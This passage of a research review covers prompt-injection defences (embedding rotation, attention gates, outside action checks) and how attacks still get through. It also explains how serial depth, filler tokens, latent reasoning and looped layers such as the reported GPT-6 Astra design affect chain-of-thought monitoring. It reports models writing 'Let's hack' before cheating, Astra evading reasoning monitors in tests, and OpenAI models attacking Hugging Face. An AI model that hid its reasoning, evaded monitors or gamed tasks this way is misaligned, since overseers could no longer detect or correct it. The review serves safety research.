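During training, the model could also learn to undo the rotation and reuse its old weights for data. Zverev and colleagues checked this by comparing the last token's vector in rotated and ordinary versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The cosine similarity started near 0, rose to 0.8 by layer 8 and ended around 0.7. The vectors had become more alike, but the rotation still had an effect. With segment embeddings, the similarity rose above 0.9.

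The researchers also trained probes to tell instruction tokens from data tokens, on prompts where half of the data sections contained instructions. With rotation, the probes were perfectly accurate from the earliest layer and remained the most accurate in later layers. With segment embeddings, the probes were also perfect at first, but their accuracy later fell to about that of probes on the ordinary model.

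Even in the ordinary model, though, the probes became reliable after several layers. A model may therefore contain information about the true label and still follow the wrong text. The probes might have relied partly on position, since the data came after the instructions. The probe results complicate Ye and colleagues' claim that no boundary exists inside the model, but the label information wouldn't make the model any safer if the components that determine which text it follows don't use it. In the rotated model, a direction associated with instructions was still active on 15% of the injected tokens, down from 39%.

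Zverev and colleagues tested rotation only on single exchanges, and it may be hard to extend to agents. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted it to gpt-oss-20b, and the model lost the ability to call tools. Another adaptation might work better.

### Gates on what each head reads

Shilov and colleagues put the separation in the attention step instead. Each head learns how much to reduce its attention to trusted text, untrusted text and the markers. If $a_j$ is a head's usual attention to position $j$, and $c_j$ is that position's label, the new attention is

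$$\tilde a_j = \frac{a_j\,\sigma(g_{c_j})}{\sum_k a_k\,\sigma(g_{c_k})}$$

where $\sigma(g)$ is a learned gate between 0 and 1. (Each head also has separate gates for each kind of token doing the reading.) If a head divides its attention equally between a request and a web page, gates of 1 and 0.1 give the request 91%. Other heads can continue to read the page normally, so the model can still summarise it. A Llama model with 70 billion weights needs only 46,080 of these gate settings, and the researchers train nothing else.

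They then trained an attacking model by trial and error. Its best attacks succeeded 97% of the time against gpt-oss-20b, 85% against a version fine-tuned to resist injections, and 10% against the gated version. The role probes also recognised tool output much better in the gated model. An attacker with access to the weights could still succeed 50% of the time, but this took about three times as much computation as for the other versions. The gates also had drawbacks. In one set of agent tasks, the Llama model completed 18.3% with gates, down from 33.7% without. In another test, gpt-oss-20b warned users about 3.1% of injections with gates, compared with 11.0% without.

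The gates can't close completely because $\sigma(g)$ is always above zero, whereas causal masking sets attention to exactly zero. Shilov and colleagues also count the model's own writing as trusted, so if a model copies a sentence from a web page into its reasoning, the copy becomes trusted.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes another design in which the application labels each token's source, and reports that it reduced the success of two adaptive attacks more than tenfold. According to the paper, this is because an attacker can't change the label. The label is reliable, but an attacker can still search for text that makes the network respond wrongly despite it.

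### Checking actions outside the network

Software outside the model can enforce a limit that doesn't depend on how the model interprets its input. Suppose the email program sends messages only to addresses that the user has approved. If an injected command leads the model to write a call that forwards the inbox to an unapproved address, the program won't carry it out. This is true whatever the model's weights are, provided that the check has no bugs and the model has no other tool that can send data out. Wallace and colleagues similarly suggest asking users to approve certain actions. Zverev and colleagues point to CaMeL and FIDES, two systems outside the model that control the flow of instructions and data, and regard them as compatible with rotation.

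Attackers can also get around this kind of constraint. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares prompt injection to attacks that make a computer run data as if it were a program. After processors gained a way to mark memory as non-executable, attackers reused program code already in memory. An injected command could likewise use only permitted actions, such as sending a false message to an approved colleague. A check on outgoing mail also doesn't stop an injection from making a summary misleading.

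Shilov and colleagues note that some tasks, such as installing a software package, require the model to follow instructions it finds in outside text. A strict separation would block the work the user asked for, and a permission check would require someone to decide which commands an installation may run.

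## Serial depth: a limit that training cannot exceed

Developers can label a passage as data or a score as wing colour, but training determines how the network uses them. However, training can't change the maximum number of serial steps a transformer can take between one written token and the next, because the computation graph sets it regardless of the weights.

This matters because many models write a chain of thought before they answer, and a person or a program can read it. Models that cheat on a task have often written something like "Let's hack" first. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommends monitoring this text for signs of intended misbehaviour. It gives two reasons why this could work. First, models tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to, though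 further training could remove this tendency. Second, a transformer's computation graph prevents it from doing some tasks without writing.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through tokens

Consider a model with 26 layers. Whatever layer 20 adds to the residual stream can affect layers 21 to 26 at the same position, and attention heads in those layers can carry it to later positions. It can't reach layers 1 to 20 at any position. Information moves to a later position only through an attention head, which also takes it up a layer. A chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before can therefore pass through at most 26 layers, however long the text is. (Programs usually store keys and values from earlier positions to save time. This doesn't open a way back, because only the heads in layer 20 read what the program stored for layer 20.)

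Results from later layers can return to earlier layers only through the output. When the program picks a token and appends it to the text, the first layer receives that token as input on the next pass, and another chain of 26 layers can start from it. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the written text, which serves as the model's working memory.

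### Counting the steps

The number of layers is a rough measure of this limit, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer, and one layer can contain many operations in sequence. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a measure from complexity theory instead. They break a network's calculation into a circuit of simple operations, called gates. A gate can combine two numbers, by adding or multiplying them for example, or apply a function to one number. Gates that don't need each other's results can run at the same time, so only the longest path through the circuit counts:

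$$\mathrm{Depth}(f) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \in C}\ \mathrm{length}(P)$$

Here $C$ is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the function $f$, and $P$ is a path through it from input to output. Without the limit on size, an enormous table of every possible input and its answer could count as a shallow circuit.

Researchers first mark the values in a language model that people can interpret, such as written tokens. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest serial computation between marked values.

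Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron applies a simple function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 4.
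- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them in the same way, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. This is an upper bound, because a different circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps. In this case a single gate can do it, because with fixed weights the network's output plotted against its single input is a line made of straight segments, and the rules allow one gate to apply any function of that kind. Finding the shallowest circuit for a language model is probably intractable, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound, which is what a safety argument requires.

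### The bound for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The smallest model has 26 layers and a residual stream 1,152 numbers wide. Adding 1,152 numbers in pairs takes 11 rounds, and such sums make up much of the depth. The longest path through a layer also includes five normalisation steps, and its total length is $151 + 2\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens the layer's heads can attend to. In 22 of the layers, heads look back at most 512 tokens, so each of these layers has a depth of 169. The other four can attend to the whole text. The steps before the first layer and after the last add 48:

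$$22 \times 169 + 4\,(151 + 2\log_2 T) + 48 = 4370 + 8\log_2 T$$

At the model's maximum length of 32,768 tokens, $\log_2 T$ is 15 and the bound is 4,490 steps. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the bound.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
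| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates a bound from a model's code in seconds, without trained weights. For the Gemma models, its bounds were 27–29% higher than those calculated by hand. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 11 billion weights per token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts designs are shallower, although this model also had only 28 layers.

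### How other designs change the depth

Other designs can carry results forward without writing them down, which can greatly increase the depth. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $D$ the width of the vectors and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of reasoning steps before the answer. The last column gives a rough count for 50 layers and 1,000 tokens or reasoning steps, counting each layer or each move to the next token as one step.

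| Design | How opaque serial depth grows | Rough count |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with written reasoning | $L(\log T + \log D)$ | 50 |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ | 1,050 |
| Continuous latent reasoning | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ | 50,000 |
| Opaque memory kept between queries | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ | Grows with use |

A recurrent network updates a hidden state at each token and passes it to the next token in the same layer. A calculation can therefore continue from token to token within one layer, and its possible length grows with the text. Some recurrent designs have less serial depth than this suggests. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) points out that the updates in one such design, Mamba, can be computed largely in parallel, so Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than that of a similar transformer.

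In continuous latent reasoning, the program feeds the model's final vector straight back into the first layer as the next "thought", instead of having the model write a token after each pass. Meta's COCONUT is the best-known example. A vector can carry far more information than one token. Training can also shape it more directly, because the training signal can pass back through a vector but not through the choice of one token from the vocabulary. Training can therefore make the vector useful to the next step whether or not a person could understand it.

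Opaque memory is a store of vectors that persists between conversations. A model could read a vector, continue the calculation and store the result, any number of times. The limit on serial depth therefore depends partly on the software around the network. If engineers add a store like this to an ordinary transformer, that limit is no longer guaranteed, even though the transformer's layers haven't changed.

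The figure for latent reasoning holds only if nobody can interpret the vectors. If researchers could reliably read them, each vector would count as an interpretable step, and the opaque serial depth would fall to that of a single pass.

### Filler tokens: more work without more depth

A limit on serial steps doesn't limit parallel work, as experiments with filler tokens show. Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, placed between a question and its answer. Each dot gives the network another position where it can calculate, but the dot carries no results from the last layer back to the first.

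Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers on a puzzle called 3SUM. The model receives a list of multi-digit items and must determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every digit position. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. With 12 items of three digits each, a four-layer model reached 100% accuracy with filler tokens but only 66% without them, which was close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data.

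The dots help because the model can check many pairs at once. At each dot, a head can attend to a different pair of items and add them. The next layer looks for a third item that completes each sum, and at the answer position the model checks whether there was a match at any dot. More items require more dots but no extra layers.

Replacing written steps with dots doesn't work when each step depends on the result of an earlier one. Pfau and colleagues also trained models on written solutions that checked the second digits of three items only if the first digits had added up correctly. When they replaced the writing with dots, these models did no better than models without dots in eight of nine runs. Training on dots alone didn't help either. The models learned to use dots only when their training included written solutions that split the puzzle into independent parts.

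The theoretical reason for this is that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve however long the input is. Filler tokens make the circuit wider but not deeper, so the model stays within TC⁰. A long enough written chain of thought can take it beyond TC⁰. Complexity theorists believe, but haven't proved, that some simple problems lie outside TC⁰, such as working out the final order of a set of objects after a long series of rearrangements. The forum post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* therefore treats the 3SUM result as evidence against long-term reasoning in secret.

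In 2024, commercial models didn't benefit from filler tokens, but some recent models benefit from them without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler tokens, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 61%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", it rose from 54% to about 72%. But when the model had to recall two facts and add them, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Filler tokens placed before the question didn't help on any of the tasks.

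Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see where each intermediate value appeared as DeepSeek V3 solved equations. With dots in place of written working, the values appeared in successively deeper layers, in the same order as when the model answered immediately, but spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. So the dots seem to spread a single pass over more positions without adding passes.

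The benefit may also be narrow. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that filler tokens had almost no effect on frontier models across its benchmarks, while repeating the question helped some models moderately. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with clear intermediate values, and such tasks might be unusually well suited to parallel work.

A row of dots would give no information to a monitor that reads only the text, but Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values from the models' internal vectors in 82–94% of cases, using a language model to interpret what they read. This is encouraging, but they knew what kind of calculation each task required, which someone looking for an unknown plan would not know.

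### From a bound on steps to readable reasoning

The argument from the graph proves that a transformer can't exceed a certain number of serial steps between tokens. Concluding that a monitor will catch a dangerous plan requires several further claims, and the evidence for them is empirical.

Korbak and colleagues think that dangerous tasks requiring planning and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers, probably need more serial steps than a single pass allows, but they call this an open question. A bound of 4,490 steps doesn't show how much planning a model can do within them. Trained models may also use much less depth than the graph permits. Csordás and colleagues found that Llama and Qwen models didn't use more of their layers for harder problems. Better training could get more reasoning out of the same depth, and some harmful actions need hardly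 any reasoning.

Another is that the text means what it appears to mean. The graph forces information through the tokens but doesn't determine how they encode it. A model could in principle hide a message in ordinary sentences, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that developers could eventually train one to do so. The main reason to think current models don't is that they first learned to predict human writing, so they start out using words roughly as people do. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching the right answer, not specifically for keeping its working readable. Korbak and colleagues warn that much more of this training could make the text drift away from normal language.

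Researchers can test for hidden meanings by paraphrasing the reasoning. If a model depends on a code in its word choice, rewording should destroy the code and make the model's answers worse. Sheffield and colleagues cite a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which training a base model on paraphrased reasoning produced about the same performance as training it on the original. This suggests most of the useful content was in the ordinary meaning. The result doesn't rule out a model that hides something only on rare, important occasions.

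For monitoring to work, the harmful part of the reasoning must also appear in the text. A model might need 10,000 tokens of written reasoning to plan a software project but only a few layers to decide to put a flaw in it, so the text would contain necessary reasoning and still look harmless. Korbak and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend monitoring as one safety measure among several. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention stress tests in which models could do a task only by reasoning in writing and had difficulty hiding that reasoning from a monitor. This is good evidence about those models, but further training could change the result.

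### A definition that developers can apply before training

To calculate opaque serial depth, someone has to decide which values count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from those values, or considering what training rewarded. They acknowledge that both involve judgment. Sheffield and colleagues, who worked on this at the safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a more specific rule. A value counts only if it is "natural-language-rooted", which has three requirements:

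- The model learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The outputs still come from the same set of options. New tokens without a human meaning don't count, nor do vectors or mixtures of several tokens.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats the outputs as another kind of data. For example, they can't train it to pack its internal vectors into English sentences and unpack them on the next pass.

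The NLS depth is the longest path between such values. Before training begins, developers can determine it from the architecture, the training recipe and how they intend to run the model.

This is possible because the definition deliberately ignores what ordinary post-training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish, its NLS depth doesn't change, and nobody can reliably predict such a change in the text before training. Sheffield and colleagues also considered requiring the text to stay readable, but this would encourage developers to train models to write clean-looking English, which could make the text a less faithful record of the reasoning. A low NLS depth shows that the design doesn't allow long serial computation that bypasses the text. Researchers still need to test whether they can understand what a particular model writes.

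The definition also excludes training that makes a model do in one pass what it used to write out in several steps. Such training shortens the text and may hide reasoning that was previously visible, but it doesn't change the maximum number of steps.

By contrast, *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that reasons in new tokens with no human meaning. Each token carries only a little information, as a word does, but Sheffield and colleagues don't count them as rooted in natural language. The model's serial depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of these tokens. A looped transformer, which some reports have linked to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, multiplies its depth by the number of times it repeats its layers.

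The numbers also depend on what a single gate is allowed to do. Sheffield and colleagues allow any operation on two 32-bit values, so one gate can do several successive steps or handle four 16-bit numbers at once. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier bound of 4,490 for the same model. They suggest that a company with a secret design report its depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both the same way.

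Under these rules, no open model with written reasoning has an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token, so using 16 times as many weights only doubles it. Latent reasoning could increase it much faster. If a model like Gemma 3 1B took 1,000 latent steps, its bound would be nearly two million.

Serial depth can also overstate a model's capacity for hidden planning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeats a small normalisation procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 12,200 steps to one path. The procedure works on 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition and suggest that a better measure might give less weight to long calculations that do very little work.

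DiffusionGemma, a Google model that revises many tokens at once, is a harder case. It passes vectors from one revision to the next alongside the text, so Sheffield and colleagues class it as deep. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), however, concludes that the model keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, but warns that future latent models may not. Sheffield and colleagues think research on interpreting such vectors is worthwhile, but they doubt it can fully replace monitoring written reasoning and expect it to work less well in larger models.

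### Advice on choosing an architecture

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, published an issue brief with the same title as Korbak and colleagues' paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work until interpretability methods offer similar insight. It treats the harm to monitoring as a significant disadvantage of latent reasoning.

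Following this advice when choosing a design is much easier than restoring readable reasoning to a finished model. But the brief also says that other considerations may override its recommendations, so a company could accept the advice and still choose latent reasoning if it expected a large enough gain in capability.

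## GPT-6 Astra and the dispute over looped layers

On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had built its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as a looped transformer. Such a model applies the same block of layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more serial computation without producing more text. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, as saying that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Neuralese is a nickname for reasoning that a model passes on as vectors instead of words.

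*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) collected other reactions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was right, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened in July, when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face.

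Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the next day. He said that the depth of the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting weaker, for reasons unrelated to architecture. Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues recommended this kind of monitoring.

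### What OpenAI confirmed

In his statement, Pachocki confirmed a ratio but didn't say whether Astra loops or how many layers it has. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, the statement would be true of both a model with 200 separate layers and one with 50 layers that run four times.

The rest comes from reporting and guesswork. The Information reported that Astra's design resembled Huginn, a looped research model from 2025, and that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the chain of thought readable. A forum post from the same week, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, includes a guess that Astra uses three or four loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but notes that nobody has officially confirmed it. According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), OpenAI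 has not confirmed reports that it deliberately made Astra's reasoning less visible to improve the model's capabilities.

Later articles often treat the looping as fact. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, for example, says that OpenAI introduced the technique with Astra. But in December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as only "reportedly" a looped transformer.

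### How looping works

Raschka explains looping with Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026. It has 22 layers:

1. The vectors for the text pass through layers 1 to 22, as in any transformer.
2. The results go back into layer 1 and pass through the same 22 layers again, with the same weights.
3. The output step turns the result of the second pass into probabilities for the next token.

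Each token therefore gets 44 layers of computation, although the model stores weights for only 22. The model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation before each token.

Now compare a block of 32 layers that runs twice with 64 separate layers. If $F$ is what the first 32 layers do to a vector $x$, and $G$ is what the next 32 do, the two models compute

$$F(F(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad G(F(x))$$

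Both models run 64 layers in sequence. The looped model is the special case in which $G = F$, so the 64 separate layers can compute everything the looped model can, and more. The two need about the same computation. They also need the same storage for keys and values from earlier tokens, because the looped model's second pass produces different ones from its first. The looped model has half as many layer weights, so it uses less memory.

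Looping also lets a model use its earlier layers again. If it identifies John Lennon only after the layers that hold the facts about him, it can still look up those facts on the second pass. A model with 64 separate layers would need a second copy of the facts in a later layer. In line with this, Raschka describes experiments in which looping improved multi-step maths but barely changed how much a model could memorise.

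Kahn reports that looped models have performed as well as ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. SMELT, a September 2026 study that is the closest comparison Raschka describes, found a much smaller saving. Among models matched for computation per token, number of weights and storage, the looped ones needed an estimated 6.8–18% less training computation to predict text as well as the ordinary ones.

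### How many loops researchers have trained

| Model | Weights | Looping |
|---|---|---|
| Huginn (2025) | 3.5 billion | 4 layers, 32 times on average in training and up to 64 in use |
| Ouro-Thinking (2025) | 2.6 billion | 48 layers, 4 times |
| Nanbeige4.2 (2026) | 3 billion | 22 layers, twice |
| Loopie (2026) | 20 billion, of which 2 billion run per token | Twice |
| SMELT (2026) | Up to 54 billion | The middle half of the layers, twice |

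More loops don't always help. Huginn's score on common-sense completions levelled off after about eight loops, although maths and programming problems benefited from more. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass made training slower and less stable, and that its small gain didn't justify the extra computation.

The larger models in the table use only two loops, which suggests that a race towards hundreds of loops isn't inevitable, but the evidence is thin. The forum post's figures for Loopie and for Huginn's training come from an AI-written summary of papers that the post's author mostly hadn't read. All of these models are also far smaller than frontier models.

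### Whether equal depth means equal concern

One defence of Astra is that monitoring depends on a model's depth rather than the layout of its layers. The forum post says a model with 32 layers looped twice is not inherently harder to monitor than one with 64 layers. Its author suspects the looped model is slightly easier to monitor, because reusing weights restricts what it can compute.

Greenblatt objected that Astra might have a "dial". Pachocki's statement would still be true if OpenAI had set the number of loops low for now but could easily raise it. If $p$ layers run once at the start, $k$ layers run $R$ times and $q$ layers run once at the end, the depth is

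$$p + kR + q$$

Huginn has two layers at each end and four in the loop, which gives it a depth of 132 layers at 32 loops and 260 at 64. The extra loops add no weights, whereas doubling the depth of an ordinary transformer would require training a deeper and more expensive model. A looped transformer therefore has a hard limit on serial depth only for a given number of loops, and the people who run the model may be able to change that number.

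Whether the extra loops would help depends on how the model was trained. Huginn's developers randomly varied the number of loops during training, which prepared the model to run with different numbers. In other looped designs, performance becomes unpredictable when the model runs more loops than it did in training. Greenblatt therefore asked whether Astra could use more loops as is or after a little fine-tuning, and whether the design makes it natural to scale up depth in later models. Pachocki's statement contains no answer to either question.

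Another objection is that the number of loops may not limit depth. In an ordinary transformer, stored keys and values don't carry results from later layers back to earlier ones. A looped model normally stores a separate set for every pass, but some designs save memory by reusing the space. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* gives an example with ten passes and space for five. Pass 6 overwrites what pass 1 stored, so when the next token goes through pass 1, it reads the previous token's results from pass 6 and can build on them. Each new token then adds roughly five passes to the chain of computation, regardless of what text the model writes.

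There is no direct evidence that Astra shares storage like this. The post reports tests of models on long chains of simple arithmetic, with no written working. Astra could handle about three times as many steps as the other models. Sharing could explain this, but so could anything else that makes a model better at mental arithmetic. A commenter replied that OpenAI's statements about depth would be close to lying if Astra did share storage between passes. Sharing can also reduce performance, as Nanbeige's developers found when they tried one version of it. Still, the objection shows that "depth of the computation graph" could mean the depth for one token or for a whole response, and Pachocki didn't say which.

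### Whether a limit in the hundreds is low enough

Geoffrey Irving, who also signed the 2025 monitoring paper, doubts that a limit of this size offers much reassurance, and called a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". He had asked experts in circuit complexity, which studies how much circuits of limited depth can compute. So far they agreed that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low.

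Fabien Roger proposed a much looser threshold, under which a model reasons mainly in text unless more than 100,000 serial operations in a row bypass the text. He estimated that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations. By that standard, a model like GPT-3 could loop about 250 times and still count as reasoning mainly in text.

Tests on open models favour Irving's view. They suggest that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of task it can do without written reasoning. If that held in general, twice the depth would mean about 2.6 doublings, or tasks roughly six times as long. A difference in depth "within a factor of two" could then make a large difference to what a model can do without written reasoning. The forum post, whose author worked on these tests, says that other differences between the models may have affected the figure, and that repeated layers will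 probably help less than new ones.

### Whether the precedent matters more than the model

Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than about what other companies would do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, with technical specifications as well as political will.

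Astra wouldn't be the first looped model. ByteDance had already released Ouro, and Nanbeige4.2 came out two months before Astra. But these are small models, and a competitor would learn much more from seeing the technique succeed in a flagship. Kokotajlo's argument depends on whether deeper looping would be commercially worthwhile, not on whether Astra is dangerous. The results of studies so far mostly favour using only a few loops.

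### How long Astra can reason without writing

Greenblatt also asked whether Astra was unusually good at reasoning without writing, which outsiders can test. The no-chain-of-thought time horizon is the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time without writing intermediate reasoning. Researchers estimate how long each task takes a person and fit a curve to the model's success rate. One form of the curve is

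$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the horizon and $s$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026, *Think Fast* estimated the horizon of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, at about 3 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, summarises the trend as a doubling roughly every year.

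In September, researchers ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks from the same collection. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks to fit the curve well. With $s$ at 0.276, the fitted curve fell slowly, from 80% success on 1-minute tasks to 50% on 150-minute tasks. On a curve this flat, a small change in the scores moves the 50% point a long way. The confidence interval for that point ran from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks in the collection.

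The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical sets of tasks, lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This raised $s$ to 0.554 and lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. When they instead left out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered, the horizon was 9 minutes. Their best guess was 15 to 40 minutes.

A commenter objected that the upper limit of an hour came mostly from the invented failures. On the real scores, Astra might well succeed on about half of new tasks lasting 2 to 4 hours. The commenter concluded that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but if it did, it would probably be above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that the fit without extra tasks was uninformative too, and that Astra already did badly on some short puzzles, so it would probably fail longer ones of the same kind. The result depends heavily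 on how many failures the researchers add. With three hypothetical sets, lasting 4, 8 and 16 hours, instead of ten, the interval ran from 10 minutes to about 5 hours.

The raw scores need no such assumption:

| Accuracy without written reasoning (%) | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Competition maths | 39 | 77 |
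| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. The improvement is clearly real and large, but too uneven for a single horizon to describe well. Horizon estimates for individual sets range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task.

Filler tokens also helped Astra on some tasks, although *Think Fast* had found that they made almost no difference to frontier models. Astra's accuracy in competition maths rose by 12 points with 500 counting tokens after the question. It gained about 4 points on a set of science questions, but filler lowered its performance on one numerical test.

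### Why the scores don't show that looping caused the gain

Astra and GPT-5.5 may differ in size, training data and much else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of looping. A better test, which outsiders can't do with Astra, would run the same model with different numbers of loops and measure its horizon at each setting.

The gain might not need any extra depth. Astra answered lookup questions with a chain of ten steps perfectly, but a transformer with 100 layers already has room for ten steps. Csordás and colleagues found that some large models don't use more of their layers for harder problems, so a training recipe that made better use of the same layers could produce a large improvement. The filler result isn't a sign of looping either. Filler normally adds parallel work, and it also helped DeepSeek V3, which doesn't loop. (If Astra did share storage between passes, filler could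 add serial steps too.)

Another explanation is better prediction of ordinary text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. According to draganover, models with lower perplexity after their initial training are consistently better at tasks they must do without writing out their reasoning. One plausible reason is that human writing often leaves out the intermediate steps. To predict the answer in a textbook that prints only the result, a model has to do the calculation in a single pass.

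This explanation doesn't rule out architecture as a contributing cause. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower perplexity and "some architectural changes" both improve reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI staff had conceded less about Astra in September, when Tomek Korbak, then at the company, attributed its lower monitorability to greater intelligence and not to architecture. In their November summary, Pachocki and colleagues don't say which changes mattered or how much those changes contributed to Astra.

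*Astra is hard to monitor*, a review of OpenAI's safety tests, argues that greater intelligence can't fully explain the change, which is too large to fit the earlier trend. It cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that put Astra's horizon on maths problems at about 30 minutes, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes expected in the review. But the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. A departure from the trend also doesn't show what caused it, and the review suggests that several factors besides looping may have contributed.

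### The decline in OpenAI's own tests

The system card, OpenAI's safety document for Astra, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". This means Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour in tests. Astra also writes less than its predecessor, so a monitor has less to read.

OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control its chain of thought, using more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to write the reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI prefers a low score because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. A high score doesn't show that a model intends to deceive, and Inc.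 Russia, a business magazine, reports that OpenAI's researchers treat it only as indirect evidence of risk.

In some tests Astra evaded monitors that read only its chain of thought, but OpenAI found no evidence of this on tasks that Astra couldn't do without written reasoning. The argument from serial depth predicts this pattern, which suggests that the limit on serial depth still constrained Astra to some extent. But as a model learns to do more without writing, the limit protects against evasion on fewer tasks.

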